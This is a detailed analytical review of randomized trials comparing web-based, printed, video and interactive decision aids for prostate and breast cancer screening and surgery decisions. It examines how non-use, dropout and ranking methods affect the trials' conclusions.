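Their results for decisional conflict do not show that web-based or mixed aids work better than brochures. Web-based aids reduced conflict (SMD 0.29), as did mixed aids (0.19), while the interval for brochures included zero. The abstract reports that only web-based and mixed aids were associated with less conflict, which is easy to misread as a difference between formats. Comparing the statistical significance of separate subgroups is a common mistake, and Cochrane specifically warns reviewers against it. If brochures had reduced conflict by 0.20, with a slightly wider interval that included zero, their effect would have been almost the same as that of the other formats but not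 statistically significant.

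## Prostate cancer screening on a website, on paper and on video

Several teams have randomized men deciding about PSA testing between different formats of the same aid, so there is no need to compare one group of trials with another. Baptista, Sampaio and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids*, found seven randomized trials of websites, with 4,714 men. In five of the seven, some of the men got a different format:

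| Trial | Setting | Website | Paper | Video | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosch, 2003 | US preventive medicine clinic | 112 | – | 114 | – |
| Krist, 2007 | US primary care | 226 | 196 | – | 75 |
| Ilic, 2008 | Australia, volunteers who answered advertisements | 56 | 50 | 55 | – |
| Evans, 2010 | General practices in South Wales | 129 | 126 | – | 259 |
| Taylor, 2013 | US primary care | 631 | 630 | – | 632 |

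Within each trial the formats had much the same content, so these trials come close to isolating the effect of format. In Ilic's trial, though, the pamphlet matched the website in both content and design, so the website was effectively an electronic pamphlet. The Evans and Taylor trials are the most relevant to interactivity because their websites had interactive features that paper can't reproduce.

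### The same text on a website and on paper

Kathryn Taylor's team at Georgetown University ran by far the largest of the five trials. Baptista and colleagues count 1,893 men, while Georgetown University Medical Center reports 1,879. The men, aged 45 to 70, got a booklet, a website or usual care, and interviewers phoned them after one month and after 13 months.

*The development of a web- and a print-based decision aid* describes how the team revised an existing booklet and then built the website to match it closely. The website added pop-out boxes with more detail about PSA testing, video testimonials, and an animated diagram in place of the printed one. The booklet had its ten values questions on a single worksheet at the end, whereas the website spread them through the text and then summarized the man's answers.

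The website also tailored the first testimonials to men's initial views on screening. According to *Men's Use of an Internet-Based Decision Aid for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2011), men who said at the start that they were certain they wanted screening got two videos against it, and men who were uncertain got two in favor. Everyone could watch the other videos.

Both aids increased knowledge and reduced decisional conflict compared with usual care. MDedge reported that no earlier study had found a reduction in conflict lasting a year. The website did no better than the booklet on either outcome. Screening rates did not differ between the groups, and 58.3% of all the men had been screened by 13 months.

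The formats differed only in satisfaction, which was higher with paper. In CancerNetwork's *Tools Affect Prostate Cancer Screening Decisions, Not Rates*, satisfaction was 60.4% with the booklet and 52.2% with the website (P = .009), and the gap was similar at 13 months. The questionnaire asked about satisfaction with the decision, although CancerNetwork describes it as satisfaction with the tool.

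Krist's trial was smaller and had a similar result. The brochure had the same content as the website, and the men given the brochure had similar knowledge and decisional conflict to those given the website. Decisional conflict also did not differ significantly between the website group and the group that got no aid, although the no-aid group had only 75 men.

*Supporting Informed Decision Making for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA) Testing* (Evans, Joseph-Williams and colleagues, 2010) tested a website called Prosdex on men aged 50 to 75 who had never had a PSA test. The website had video clips, animations and a "decision stacker", a five-point scale on which men could record, as they read, how far they were for or against testing. A second group got the text of the website on paper. Two control groups got neither, and only one of those groups filled in the first questionnaire.

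The knowledge quiz had 12 true-or-false questions. A right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one, and a blank counted as zero, so scores could range from -12 to 12.

| Outcome | Website | Paper | Control group with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, -12 to 12 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Decisional conflict, 0 to 100 | 40.4 | 38.5 | 47.7 |
| Very likely or certain to have the test | 40% | 53% | 58% |
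| Had a PSA test within six months | 3.1% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The website and paper groups did not differ significantly on any of the first three outcomes. Both had less conflict than the control group, but their average conflict scores were still above 37.5, the level at which people tend to put off a decision. The paper group had an unfair advantage on the quiz because those men could look back at the text while they answered, and the website group could not.

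Evans and colleagues report that uptake of testing was lower in the website group than in the paper group or the questionnaire control group, with a P value of .014. That value comes from a single test across all four groups, so it does not specifically compare the website with paper. The test also included a fourth group, which received neither an aid nor the first questionnaire and had the lowest uptake, at 1.6%. The percentages imply that 4 men in the website group and 11 in the paper group had the test. Comparing only those two groups gives a P value of about .05, or about .09 with the usual correction for small counts.

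Evans and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire itself prompted men to get tested and that the website counteracted this. That is possible, but so few men had the test that the effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

They also found that in the website group, men who knew more were less inclined to have the test (correlation -0.27, P = .01), while the paper group showed no significant correlation (-0.10, P = .38). The difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance in groups of fewer than 90, and the correlation between knowledge and attitude was -0.49 in both groups, so this is weak evidence that the website helped men act on what they had learned.

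Baptista and colleagues pooled the comparisons between websites and paper:

| Outcome | Website against paper (95% confidence interval) | Website against usual care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, SMD | 0.00 (-0.11 to 0.11) | 0.46 (0.18 to 0.75) |
| Knowledge, points out of 100 | -0.01 (-2.23 to 2.22) | 10.66 (6.78 to 14.53) |
| Decisional conflict, points out of 100 | 0.68 (-1.46 to 2.83) | -7.07 (-9.44 to -4.71) |
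| Had a PSA test, risk ratio | 1.04 (0.97 to 1.12) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.11) |

The intervals for websites against paper are narrow and allow for the website adding at most about two points of knowledge over paper, compared with the 11 points that websites added over usual care. Baptista and colleagues report that the two formats perform similarly on knowledge and decisional conflict, and they rate the evidence for this as high quality.

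The pooled results for knowledge and decisional conflict come from only the Taylor and Ilic trials, because the other two did not report usable standard deviations. Taylor's trial contributed 1,261 of the 1,367 men, or 92%. The pooled estimate of zero is therefore essentially the result of one large, well-matched trial, though the three small trials are consistent with it.

### Websites against videos

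Videos seem to do better than websites. In the two trials that compared them, Frosch's from 2003 and Ilic's, the website groups had lower knowledge scores, with a pooled SMD of -0.50 (-0.88 to -0.12). The difference is about 12 points out of 100, slightly more than the benefit of a website over usual care.

The difference was no longer significant when Baptista and colleagues removed trials at high risk of bias. But removing Frosch's trial left only Ilic's, with about 55 men per group, so the loss of significance does little to show that bias caused the difference. Frosch's trial was rated high-risk for a lack of blinding, and it is hard to see how men could be kept from knowing whether they were watching a video or using a website. A better reason to doubt the difference is that many men in Frosch's website group never looked at the website.

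Only 53.5% of the men in the website group saw the whole presentation, and 39.5% saw none of it. The video group had a set time for watching, while the website group had to find the time themselves. When Frosch's team compared only the men who had gone through all the material, the difference in knowledge was smaller and not significant. Ilic's team also found no significant difference in knowledge in a trial where nearly all the men in both groups said they had gone through everything.

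Baptista and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.12 (1.01 to 1.25) for PSA screening with websites compared with videos, which means that more men in the website group had the test. Confusingly, they describe this as "a slight decrease" in screening with websites. In the trial itself, too, more men asked for a PSA test after the website than after the video. If 70 of every 100 men in the video group had the test, a ratio of 1.12 would mean about 78 of every 100 in the website group.

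The figure comes only from Frosch's trial, so non-use could explain it too. A man who never opened the website had no new reason to change his mind about the test. In Ilic's trial, men reported whether they wanted the test, and the difference was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance (risk ratio 1.29, 0.99 to 1.67).

### How non-use shrinks an effect

Trials normally analyze people in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used what they were given. This keeps the groups comparable, but non-users lower the average effect.

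Suppose that a website and a video with the same content each add 20 points of knowledge for anyone who sees all of it, and that everyone assigned the video watches it. The video group gains 20 points on average. The website group has Frosch's figures for use. If the 7% who saw part of the website gained half as much as those who saw all of it, the average gain is:

(0.535 × 20) + (0.07 × 10) + (0.395 × 0) = 11.4 points

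The video appears 8.6 points better, although the two formats work equally well for people who see them. Those 8.6 points are most of the 12-point difference in the pooled result.

Many men in the website trials did not use the material, though the share varied widely. The table includes two trials without a paper or video group. Frosch, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2008) randomized 611 men among four sets of online material, and Allen's 2010 trial recruited men at their workplaces.

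| Trial | What counted as use | Share of the website group |
|---|---|---|
| Frosch, 2003 | Saw the whole presentation | 53.5% |
| Frosch, 2008 | Clicked on the link | 86.7% |
| Ilic, 2008 | Said they had gone through all of it | 96% |
| Allen, 2010 | Viewed the aid | 23% to 59% |
| Evans, 2010 | Viewed the website, from server logs | 64% |
| Taylor, 2013 | Opened the website, from tracking software | 48% |

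The highest figure comes from volunteers' self-reports, which tend to overstate use. In Taylor's trial, 189 men in the website group told interviewers they hadn't used the website, but tracking software showed that 275 of 531 had never opened it. In the booklet group, 99 men said they hadn't used the booklet. The trial couldn't track booklet use, so the true number may be higher.

The zero difference between the website and the booklet could reflect how many men used each one. Suppose the website added 15 points for the men who opened it and the booklet added 9 for those who read it. If 48% opened the website and 80% read the booklet, each group would gain 7.2 points on average, and the trial would find no difference. Taylor's result therefore shows that *offering* men a website worked no better than offering them a booklet, but not whether the website was better for the men who used it.

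Comparing only the users would not settle this. Men who opened Taylor's website were more likely than the others in their group to be white, to have been screened before and to use the internet every day, so they might have scored higher on the quiz anyway.

A better method is to divide the average effect by the share of people who used the aid. In the example above, 7.2 / 0.48 gives back the 15 points. This keeps the benefit of randomization if being offered a website has no effect on men who don't open it. But it also divides the uncertainty by 0.48, so an effect that wasn't significant won't become significant.

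Trials also need more patients when some participants don't use the aid. If half the group ignores it, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to 0.15, and the number of patients needed per group rises from about 175 to about 700.

In *Supporting Informed Decision Making Online in 20 Minutes*, Joseph-Williams (2010) found from the Evans trial's server logs that 82 of the 129 men in the website group had viewed Prosdex. Another 30 never tried, and 17 tried but had software problems, such as being unable to install the required Flash player. Those 17 still filled in the questionnaire. Adding the 73 men who saw the website and answered in full gives 90, which is about the number of men included in the website group's average.

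Nearly a fifth of the men included in the website group's average of 4.9 (17 of the 90) had apparently never seen the website. If those 17 averaged 2.2, like the control group, then the other 73 must have averaged (90 × 4.9 - 17 × 2.2) / 73, or about 5.5. They would then no longer trail the paper group, which averaged 5.4.

Most of the 82 men who did get into the website ignored its interactive parts. Sixty-four watched none of the 25 videos, and 44 watched none of the animations. Thirty-seven used the decision stacker, most of them only once. On average, the men spent 20 minutes on the website and viewed 32 of its 60 pages. The trial is a weak test of interactivity, because for many of the men it compared text on a screen with the same text on paper.

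The average of 32 pages also combines light and heavy users. Thirty-seven men viewed no more than 40% of the pages, 27 viewed at least 80%, and only 18 fell in between. The light users viewed just 5% of the section on making a choice.

Men who viewed more pages knew more (correlation 0.69) and were less inclined to have the test (-0.44). Joseph-Williams concludes that using the website more leads to more informed decisions. This is probably true to some extent, since people rarely learn from pages they haven't opened. But men who were already curious or well informed may also have opened more pages, and we can't separate the two explanations using the logs.

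The men who opened Taylor's website used its interactive features much more. *Men's Use of an Internet-Based Decision Aid for Prostate Cancer Screening* reports that 84% of them used the values tool and that more than half watched each testimonial. Only 45% of the men who read the booklet said they had completed the worksheet, probably because the booklet left the values questions to the end, while the website presented them along the way.

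Even the website's large advantage in getting its users to do the exercise mostly disappears once non-users are included, because fewer men used the website than the booklet. Of the 531 men in the website group, about 215 (40%) used the values tool. In the booklet group, about 200 of roughly 540 men (37%) said they had completed the worksheet.

Some of this evidence is old. In interviews beforehand, which began in 2007, 52% of the men in Taylor's trial said they would prefer paper and 37% a website, although more than 90% had internet access. Men of the same age today are probably more willing to open a link, and they no longer need Flash. But lack of access was not the main obstacle even then, and people still ignore links.

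A clinic choosing what to send out is right to use the average across everyone, including people who never opened the aid, because some of its own patients will ignore links too. The effect on people who used the aid matters more to someone designing a tool that people must go through before they can proceed, but these trials measured that effect poorly.

### Ranking the formats

In *Efficacy of decision aid delivery modes in prostate cancer screening*, Ang, Kong and colleagues (2025) updated the evidence to August 2023. They drew on seven systematic reviews and used network meta-analysis to compare five kinds of aid: website, print, video, multimedia and computer-based. Websites ranked first across the main outcomes and print ranked second.

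The ranking is less decisive than it sounds, because a ranking puts one format first even when the differences are tiny. There were no significant differences between the formats in participants' knowledge, decisional conflict, preference for taking part in the decision or intention to have the test.

Ang and colleagues ranked the formats by a score called the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, which runs from 0% for a format certain to be the worst to 100% for one certain to be the best. Suppose there are only two formats, and websites beat print by 1 point on knowledge, with a standard error of 3. The probability that websites are better is about 63%, so they score 63% and print scores 37%. Websites rank first, although the difference is too small to matter and might well be in the other direction.

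The formats did differ in how many men took part in the decision with their doctor. Compared with computer-based aids, the risk ratio was 1.99 for websites (1.32 to 3.01), 1.82 for print (1.23 to 2.69) and 1.51 for multimedia (1.02 to 2.24). The website and print figures are close and their intervals largely overlap, so they are little evidence for choosing a website over a leaflet. The results also fit poorly with the idea that interactivity is what helps, because a computer program can be as interactive as a website, yet computer-based aids did worse than print on this outcome.

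Fewer men had the test after a computer-based aid than after the other formats. Ang and colleagues also found that aids in general reduced screening compared with usual care. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* and Baptista and colleagues had found no significant effect on screening, so the evidence on whether aids change men's behavior is mixed.

### Watching preferences change

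In most trials, researchers measure a man's preference only once or twice, which shows little about what changed his mind. *Assessing Preference Shift and Effects on Patient Knowledge and Decisional Conflict* (Scalia, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) followed preferences step by step among people who had found an online aid, Option Grid, on their own. The aid took every user through the same ten common questions about PSA testing in the same order, and asked after each one whether they would have the test.

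Of the 467 people who started, 186 finished. Scalia and colleagues excluded 22 women and analyzed the remaining 164 users. The number who wanted the test fell from 121 at the start to 47 at the end, as 76 users switched to not wanting it and 2 switched to wanting it.

Scalia and colleagues linked the change to three questions. The first was about what the test involves, the third gave the figure that 30% of men with a high PSA have prostate cancer, and the seventh was about risks, including that the test can't show whether a cancer is aggressive. They suggested information about risk may be the "active ingredient".

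That is plausible, but the analysis is too unreliable to single out individual questions. Some groups were so small that the model produced odds ratios in the millions with no usable confidence intervals. The questions also came in a fixed order, so a man who changed his mind at question seven had already read the first six, and might have reacted differently if question seven had come first.

The share of users with decisional conflict fell from 89.0% before using the aid to 42.7% afterwards. Users counted as having conflict if they answered "no" to at least one of four questions about whether they felt sure, informed, clear about their values and supported. The abstract's figures, 11.0% before and 57.3% after, are the shares of users *without* conflict.

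Nearly half of the users turned against a test they had wanted. Their average quiz score barely changed, from 4.64 to 4.88 out of 5, and users who learned more were no more likely to change their preference. This may be because the quiz was too easy, since 68% had a perfect score before they began.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the aid. The 281 people who dropped out may have included many who still wanted the test and saw no reason to continue. Asking someone ten times whether he is sure about a test might also make him less sure. The website also offered the same information as a static PDF, but Scalia and colleagues analyzed only the interactive version, so we don't know whether men who read the PDF changed their minds as often.

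## Breast cancer decisions: interactive websites against static information

In the prostate trials, the interactive parts of the websites were optional, and many men skipped them or never opened the site. One breast cancer trial was a stronger test of interactivity because the website randomized women after they had logged in, and those who got the interactive version had to go through it in order.

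They were choosing between a lumpectomy, which removes the tumor and keeps the breast, and a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. Women who can have either operation live equally long whichever they choose. A lumpectomy usually comes with radiation, and the two operations affect quality of life differently, so the choice depends largely on what the woman cares about.

### The two versions of iCanDecide

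A University of Michigan team built the site, called iCanDecide. Hawley, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Study protocol*, explain that surgical practices gave newly diagnosed women a packet with a login code. Women who logged in and consented filled in a short survey, and then the website assigned them to one of two versions. The interactive version had three parts:

- **Knowledge building.** The site states a key fact, such as how often cancer comes back after surgery, asks a question to check that the woman has understood it, and then offers more detail.
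- **Your priorities.** The woman works through hypothetical scenarios, from which the program calculates what matters most to her. It then draws a bar graph of how well each treatment fits. If she wants to keep her breast, the lumpectomy bar is taller.
- **Communicating with your doctor.** This part gives tailored guidance on talking to clinicians. According to *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools*, it includes a patient's testimonial chosen to suit the user.

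The static version had similar content but none of these features. It worked like an ordinary health website, with a menu on the left and pages that women could read in any order.

The main outcome was a "high-quality decision", which is close to informed choice. A woman had to score high on a knowledge quiz four to five weeks later, and her treatment had to fit the preferences she had stated while using the site. *Improving Breast Cancer Surgical Treatment Decision Making* (2018) reports that, among 537 women from 22 practices, the odds of a high-quality decision were twice as high with the interactive version (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 2.92). The table adds rates from Michigan Medicine, the university's news service, and from a later analysis of chemotherapy decisions.

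| Outcome | Interactive | Static |
|---|---|---|
| High knowledge about surgery | 61% | 42% |
| Treatment fitted the woman's values | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Felt prepared to decide | 50% | 33% |
| High knowledge about chemotherapy and similar treatment | 52.9% | 39.9% |

Odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it, so twice the odds does not mean twice as many women. For knowledge about surgery, the odds were 61/39 = 1.56 with the interactive version and 42/58 = 0.72 with the static one. The ratio of these odds is about 2.2, although 61 is only about one and a half times 42.

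The difference also looks larger as a percentage of women with high knowledge than as a quiz score. In *Improving patient-centered communication in breast cancer*, the protocol for their next trial, Hawley, Kidwell and colleagues (2023) put the effect at half a standard deviation, or slightly less than one extra right answer. The quiz had five questions, so one more right answer was often enough to move a woman from low to high knowledge.

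A difference of half a standard deviation is still large for a comparison between two aids, given that the websites in the prostate trials did no better than paper. In the breast cancer trial, both groups read about the same subjects on a screen, and the interactive group knew more a month later. The result was similar for women who were already leaning strongly toward one operation.

The interactive version did not improve values-choice agreement, even though it had a section on values. About 80% of women in each group chose a treatment that fitted their stated preferences. The difference was -2.8 points, with a confidence interval from about -10 to 4, based on the 245 and 251 women who answered the follow-up survey. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the interval just includes the small benefit that *Clarifying Values* found for explicit exercises, about 4 fewer mismatches per 100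 people.

The interactive version affected the women's knowledge more than their feelings about the decision. Women who used it felt better prepared (P = .027), but there was no significant difference in how much they had deliberated or how they rated the quality of their decision.

Two weeks after enrolling, women could return for a second module on chemotherapy. In *Improving informed breast cancer systemic treatment decision-making*, Hawley, An and colleagues tested knowledge with four true-or-false questions and counted three or four right answers as high. Guessing every answer would produce a high score 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. In the static group, 39.9% scored high, only a little better than guessing. In the interactive group, 52.9% did, which is a real improvement, but nearly half the group still fell short on an easy test.

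Among women who did not have chemotherapy, 87.1% of the interactive group and 75.2% of the static group gave their decision a high rating. Hawley and colleagues call this difference significant, but its P value is .06.

### Which part of iCanDecide helped

IPDAS's *Chapter H*, a background chapter for the decision aid standards, separates three properties of web aids. An aid is linear if users must complete it in a fixed order, and open otherwise. It is interactive if users do more than read, and dynamic rather than static if different users see different content. The two versions of iCanDecide differed in all three ways, so the trial can't show which difference raised knowledge.

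The interactive site's fixed order may have mattered most. Sarah Hawley told Michigan Medicine that its users "couldn't just bounce around". Women in the static group could skip pages, as people usually do when they can. In the Evans trial, men viewed about half of the pages on the PSA website. If women in the static group skipped the page on recurrence, they would have gotten the question about it wrong, and the interactive group would have done better because more of them had read the facts. In that case, a static site with a "next" button and no menu might have worked as well.

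This also makes the word "interactive" harder to interpret. In Syrowatka and colleagues' review, the interactive feature with the best results was freedom to choose what to read, but the static version of iCanDecide gave women more of that freedom than the interactive version did. The interactive version let them open extra detail only after the key fact and the question about it.

Hawley and colleagues credit the knowledge-building section and argue that presenting very simple facts first and building on them should become the standard way to educate patients. That fits the results, since knowledge improved while agreement between patients' values and their choices did not. But the section combined short facts, a fixed order and questions, so the short facts alone may not explain the improvement. A booklet could also start with short facts.

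The effect of tailoring is even harder to isolate. The trial can't show whether tailoring itself works as poorly as Syrowatka and colleagues' review suggests, because some of iCanDecide's features are both tailored and interactive. The bar graph, for example, responds to what the woman does and also shows her content that other women don't see.

A trial with four versions could separate the effects of two features, the questions and the fixed order, by giving women one, both or neither. If 537 women were split evenly among the versions, about 268 would get the questions and about 268 would get the fixed order. Such a trial could test both features with no more women than iCanDecide used, as long as neither feature changes the effect of the other. The team's next trial instead tests modules on worry and emotional support. All the women get the interactive version in a fixed order, and half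 also get the modules.

### A richer website against a one-page brochure

An Italian trial shows how a difference in content can be mistaken for a benefit of format. In *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, Roberto, Colombo and colleagues (2020) randomized 2,119 women whom six regional programs were about to invite to breast screening for the first time. The cutoffs for informed choice described earlier come from the trial's protocol, *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*.

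One group got a website with 19 screens, which women could visit in any order, and a page of sliders for marking what counted for or against screening. The other group got a single web page of black-and-white text assembled from the programs' existing brochures. Only the website explained that experts disagree about the benefits and harms, gave the number of deaths without screening, and included references and advice on prevention.

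Of the women who completed the study, 43.9% in the website group and 36.9% in the brochure group made an informed choice (P = .03). Fewer women in the website group had decisional conflict (14.4% against 19.3%). Attendance at screening was almost identical, at 84% and 83%. More than 90% of both groups had a positive attitude to screening and intended to go, so whether a choice counted as informed depended almost entirely on the knowledge quiz. These are some of the questions:

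| What women needed to know | Website, % right | Brochure, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Some doctors and researchers question screening | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble | 38.3 | 25.2 |
| Some women get treatment they do not need | 37.7 | 26.6 |
| An abnormal mammogram does not always mean cancer | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| A mammogram does not find every cancer | 64.2 | 65.7 |
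| Regular mammograms do not prevent breast cancer | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| How many women in 1,000 avoid dying because of screening | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| How many in 1,000 get treatment for a harmless cancer | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| How many in 1,000 die of breast cancer without screening | 21.1 | 25.6 |

The website group did better on three questions, all about overdiagnosis, overtreatment or the controversy. The brochure didn't mention the controversy and covered overdiagnosis more briefly. The groups scored about the same on the other seven non-numerical questions.

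Adding up the percentages of correct answers for all 13 questions gives an average of about 7.7 right answers for website users and 7.5 for brochure readers. About two-thirds of this difference of about a quarter of a question comes from the question on the controversy. Adding a paragraph on the controversy to the brochure might have closed most of the gap.

The brochure group did better on all three questions about numbers, although only the difference on deaths avoided was statistically significant. Roberto and colleagues suggest that fewer figures on one printable page were easier to find and remember. The women in the website group visited an average of 4.8 pages, so many probably never saw the relevant figures. Those who did could have seen several conflicting estimates of the same benefit. Giving several estimates is more honest than giving one, but it makes the quiz's correct answer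 harder to remember.

The website group was also better informed at the start. Before seeing either version, 23.1% of the website group and 18.3% of the brochure group already met the definition of informed choice. Informed choice rose by 20.8 points with the website and 18.6 points with the brochure, a difference of 2.2 points. Comparing these gains overcorrects for the baseline difference, because women's answers before the study only partly predict their answers afterwards. A proper adjustment would probably put the website's benefit between 2 and 7 points.

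More than half of the women also dropped out. Roberto and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat, which should include everyone assigned to each group, but theirs includes only the 1,001 women who answered the second questionnaire. Their table of patient characteristics has columns for a "randomised sample" of 601 women in the website group and 517 in the brochure group. These add up to 1,118, exactly the number who dropped out, so the columns seem to describe the dropouts. If so, the website group lost 56% of its women and the brochure group lost 49%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

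The dropouts could matter a great deal, because the website's 19 screens may have put off the women who found the subject hardest. If every dropout is counted as uninformed, 207 of 1,073 women (19.3%) made an informed choice with the website and 195 of 1,046 (18.6%) with the brochure, which is practically no difference. That assumption is extreme, but the website's advantage would also disappear if the brochure's dropouts were as well informed as the women who stayed and 31% of the website's dropouts made an informed choice instead of 44%.

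So the trial is decent evidence that explaining overdiagnosis helps some women understand it, without reducing attendance where nearly everyone already wants to be screened. The trial only weakly supports the claim that a dynamic website works better than a static page.

### What the 2025 review adds

*Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making* (Villain, 2025) reviewed 31 papers on 22 interactive tools for breast screening, including the Italian website. Sixteen of the tools were tailored to the individual woman based on an assessment of, for example, her cancer risk or her reasons for avoiding screening. The other six did no individual assessment but had what the review calls "features with tailoring", such as the sliders on the Italian website.

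Most of the pooled trials compared interactive tools with usual care, and they found larger effects than the Italian trial did. Interactive tools raised knowledge by an average of 0.75 correct answers (0.31 to 1.19), although the quizzes differed in length. Three tools without individual tailoring increased informed choice, with a pooled risk ratio of 1.60 (1.09 to 2.33). The Italian trial was one of those three, and its ratio was only 43.9 / 36.9 = 1.19, so the two trials against usual care must have averaged more than 1.60. The knowledge results also became more consistent when Villain excluded the Italian trial, the only one of them that used a website as the control. Interactive tools seem to have a much smaller advantage when the control group also gets decent written information.

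The review's main conclusion is that the degree of tailoring has the most influence on women's decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. Tools without individual tailoring improved knowledge more than tailored ones (P = .02), which agrees with Syrowatka and colleagues' findings. But in this analysis, all the tailored tools had been tested on women who were not attending screening, and all the others on the general population. The difference could therefore be because non-attenders learn less, whatever tool they use.

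Attendance has a similar problem. Tailored tools increased attendance over 12 to 16 months (risk ratio 1.14, 1.07 to 1.23), while a mixture of tools had no significant effect in the first six months. Many of the tailored tools drew on theories of how to change health behavior, and several came with reminders, appointment booking or a report for the doctor. A tool that sends a woman a reminder and lets her book online may well get her to a clinic without helping her decide whether to go. In two trials, tools tailored to a woman's cancer risk also made women more worried.

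Villain is concerned that untailored tools could harm screening programs, because in two trials they increased the share of women who intended *not* to be screened (risk ratio 1.88, 1.43 to 2.48). This increase is a drawback if the goal is high attendance. Under the IPDAS standards, however, an aid should not recommend either option, so the increase is a problem only if those women misunderstood the facts or went against their own values.

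The review recommends an "on-demand" design that gives all women a minimum of important information and lets them choose how much more to read. iCanDecide, despite its fixed order, also made the key facts compulsory and the detail optional. The Italian website made nearly everything optional, and its users saw about a quarter of it.

### Feeling informed without knowing more

In the third trial, the women who got the aid felt better informed but did not score significantly higher on a knowledge quiz. Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, tested a web aid in ten US clinics with many disadvantaged patients. All the clinics began with usual care and switched to the aid at randomly assigned times (a stepped wedge design). The aid combined text with videos of patients' cases, so it was closer to the static version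 of iCanDecide than to the interactive one. The clinics emailed women a link to the aid before they met the surgeon.

Only 44% of the women in the aid group looked at the aid. In the usual-care group, 58% said they had read some kind of information.

| Outcome | Aid | Usual care | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed, 0 to 10 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.36 (0.18 to 2.55) |
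| Knowledge, 0 to 100 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 2.74 (-5.56 to 11.03) |

The estimated effects allow for the clinic, the surgeon, changes over time and the pandemic, which is why they differ from simple subtraction.

Women rated how informed they felt just before seeing the surgeon, but they took the quiz in a survey sent the day after. In between, a surgeon had explained the options to both groups. The women with the aid may really have known more when they said they felt informed, and the others may have caught up during the consultation. Nobody tested the women's knowledge beforehand, so the trial can't show whether the aid gave them false confidence.

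Low use of the aid may also explain the result, as in the prostate trials. If the 44% who looked at it gained 12 points on knowledge, about the average in the 2024 Cochrane review, the whole group's average would rise by about 5 points. That is well within the confidence interval, so the trial could easily have missed a normal effect. Schumacher and colleagues favor this explanation. In their pilot work, 85% of patients reviewed the aid and the group averaged 80% on knowledge.

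The usual-care group had also found information elsewhere, and ordinary websites can be quite good. In an earlier trial by Heather Neuman, who chaired this one, women got either a web aid or standard websites, according to The ASCO Post. The two groups did about equally well on questions about survival, second operations and recurrence, and both rated their information 8 out of 10 for helpfulness.

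Low use explains the knowledge result better than it explains why the group felt more informed. The effect on feeling informed remained after Schumacher and colleagues adjusted for whether women had reviewed any information (1.96, 0.71 to 3.21). Perhaps receiving a link from the clinic was reassuring in itself, or clinics adopting the aid also began to explain more in other ways. The adjustment is rough, though, because one group was asked about the aid and the other about any information at all. A woman who was offered the aid but ignored it and read three other websites would count as having reviewed nothing.

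The gap between the two outcomes might also be partly due to chance. The effect was about 0.42 standard deviations for feeling informed and 0.13 for knowledge, and the intervals are wide enough that the two effects could easily be the same. However, the aid group was better educated, with 31% of its women lacking a college degree compared with 42% in usual care. After adjustment for age, race, education and neighborhood, the effects were about 0.61 and 0.03, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

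Other results also suggest that how informed people feel can differ from how much they know. Black women scored about 7 points lower than white women on the quiz but felt slightly more informed, by about 1 point out of 10 in one of the models. The women gave these ratings before their consultations, so while the consultations may have left some women with an undeserved sense of understanding, that can't fully explain the ratings.

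In other studies, the two measures are usually correlated, though not strongly. A Dutch study of pregnancy scans, *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, found that people who had made an informed choice also felt better informed. Among men with prostate cancer, *When study site contributes to outcomes in a multi-center randomized trial* found that those who knew more felt more informed. Men also felt more informed if they already preferred a treatment, had seen more than one doctor, or were at one particular hospital, while anxious men felt less informed. A man who has made up his mind may feel he knows enough because he has stopped looking for information.

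*A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Implementation of BREASTChoice* (2025) found a mismatch in the other direction, with a tool for decisions about breast reconstruction raising knowledge without affecting the other decision outcomes. In the Italian trial, the website group had less decisional conflict even though it did worse on the numbers.

Schumacher and colleagues see some value in feeling informed. They argue that patients need a sense of "power" as well as knowledge to take part in a decision, and that a woman who feels informed may speak up when she would otherwise defer to the surgeon. That could help if it leads her to ask questions, but it could do harm if she feels so well informed that she doesn't ask any. The trial's result is compatible with both possibilities. The easiest way to learn more would be to add the five quiz questions to the form that women already fill in before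 the consultation.

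## Interactive risk graphics that led to worse choices

In the iCanDecide trial, women who had to work through questions about the key facts knew more a month later than women who could browse. This may be because people process information more deeply when they have to do something with it. Several teams have tested this idea by asking people to draw a risk or click to explore it instead of looking at a finished picture. The early results were encouraging, but in a much larger experiment, people who drew the risks made worse choices.

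### Early support from a bar chart and a clickable grid

Natter and Berry (2005), in *Effects of active information processing on the understanding of risk information*, gave people a written scenario about a prescription for a made-up drug that causes side effects in 2% of those who take it. In the first experiment, the active group drew the risk on a bar chart before answering questions. In the second, the active group answered a reflective question instead. Both active groups estimated the risk more accurately than people who did neither. Those who drew the chart also rated side effects as less likely, and those who answered the reflective question were more satisfied with the information and thought the drug less of a risk to their health.

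The second experiment showed a benefit without any drawing, so the benefit may have come from stopping to think about the number. It is also unclear what the first experiment compared. *Cool but Counterproductive* (Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman, 2011) reports that the passive group looked at a finished bar graph, but *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reports that it only read the number. If the later description is right, the benefit in the first experiment could have come from having a chart at all.

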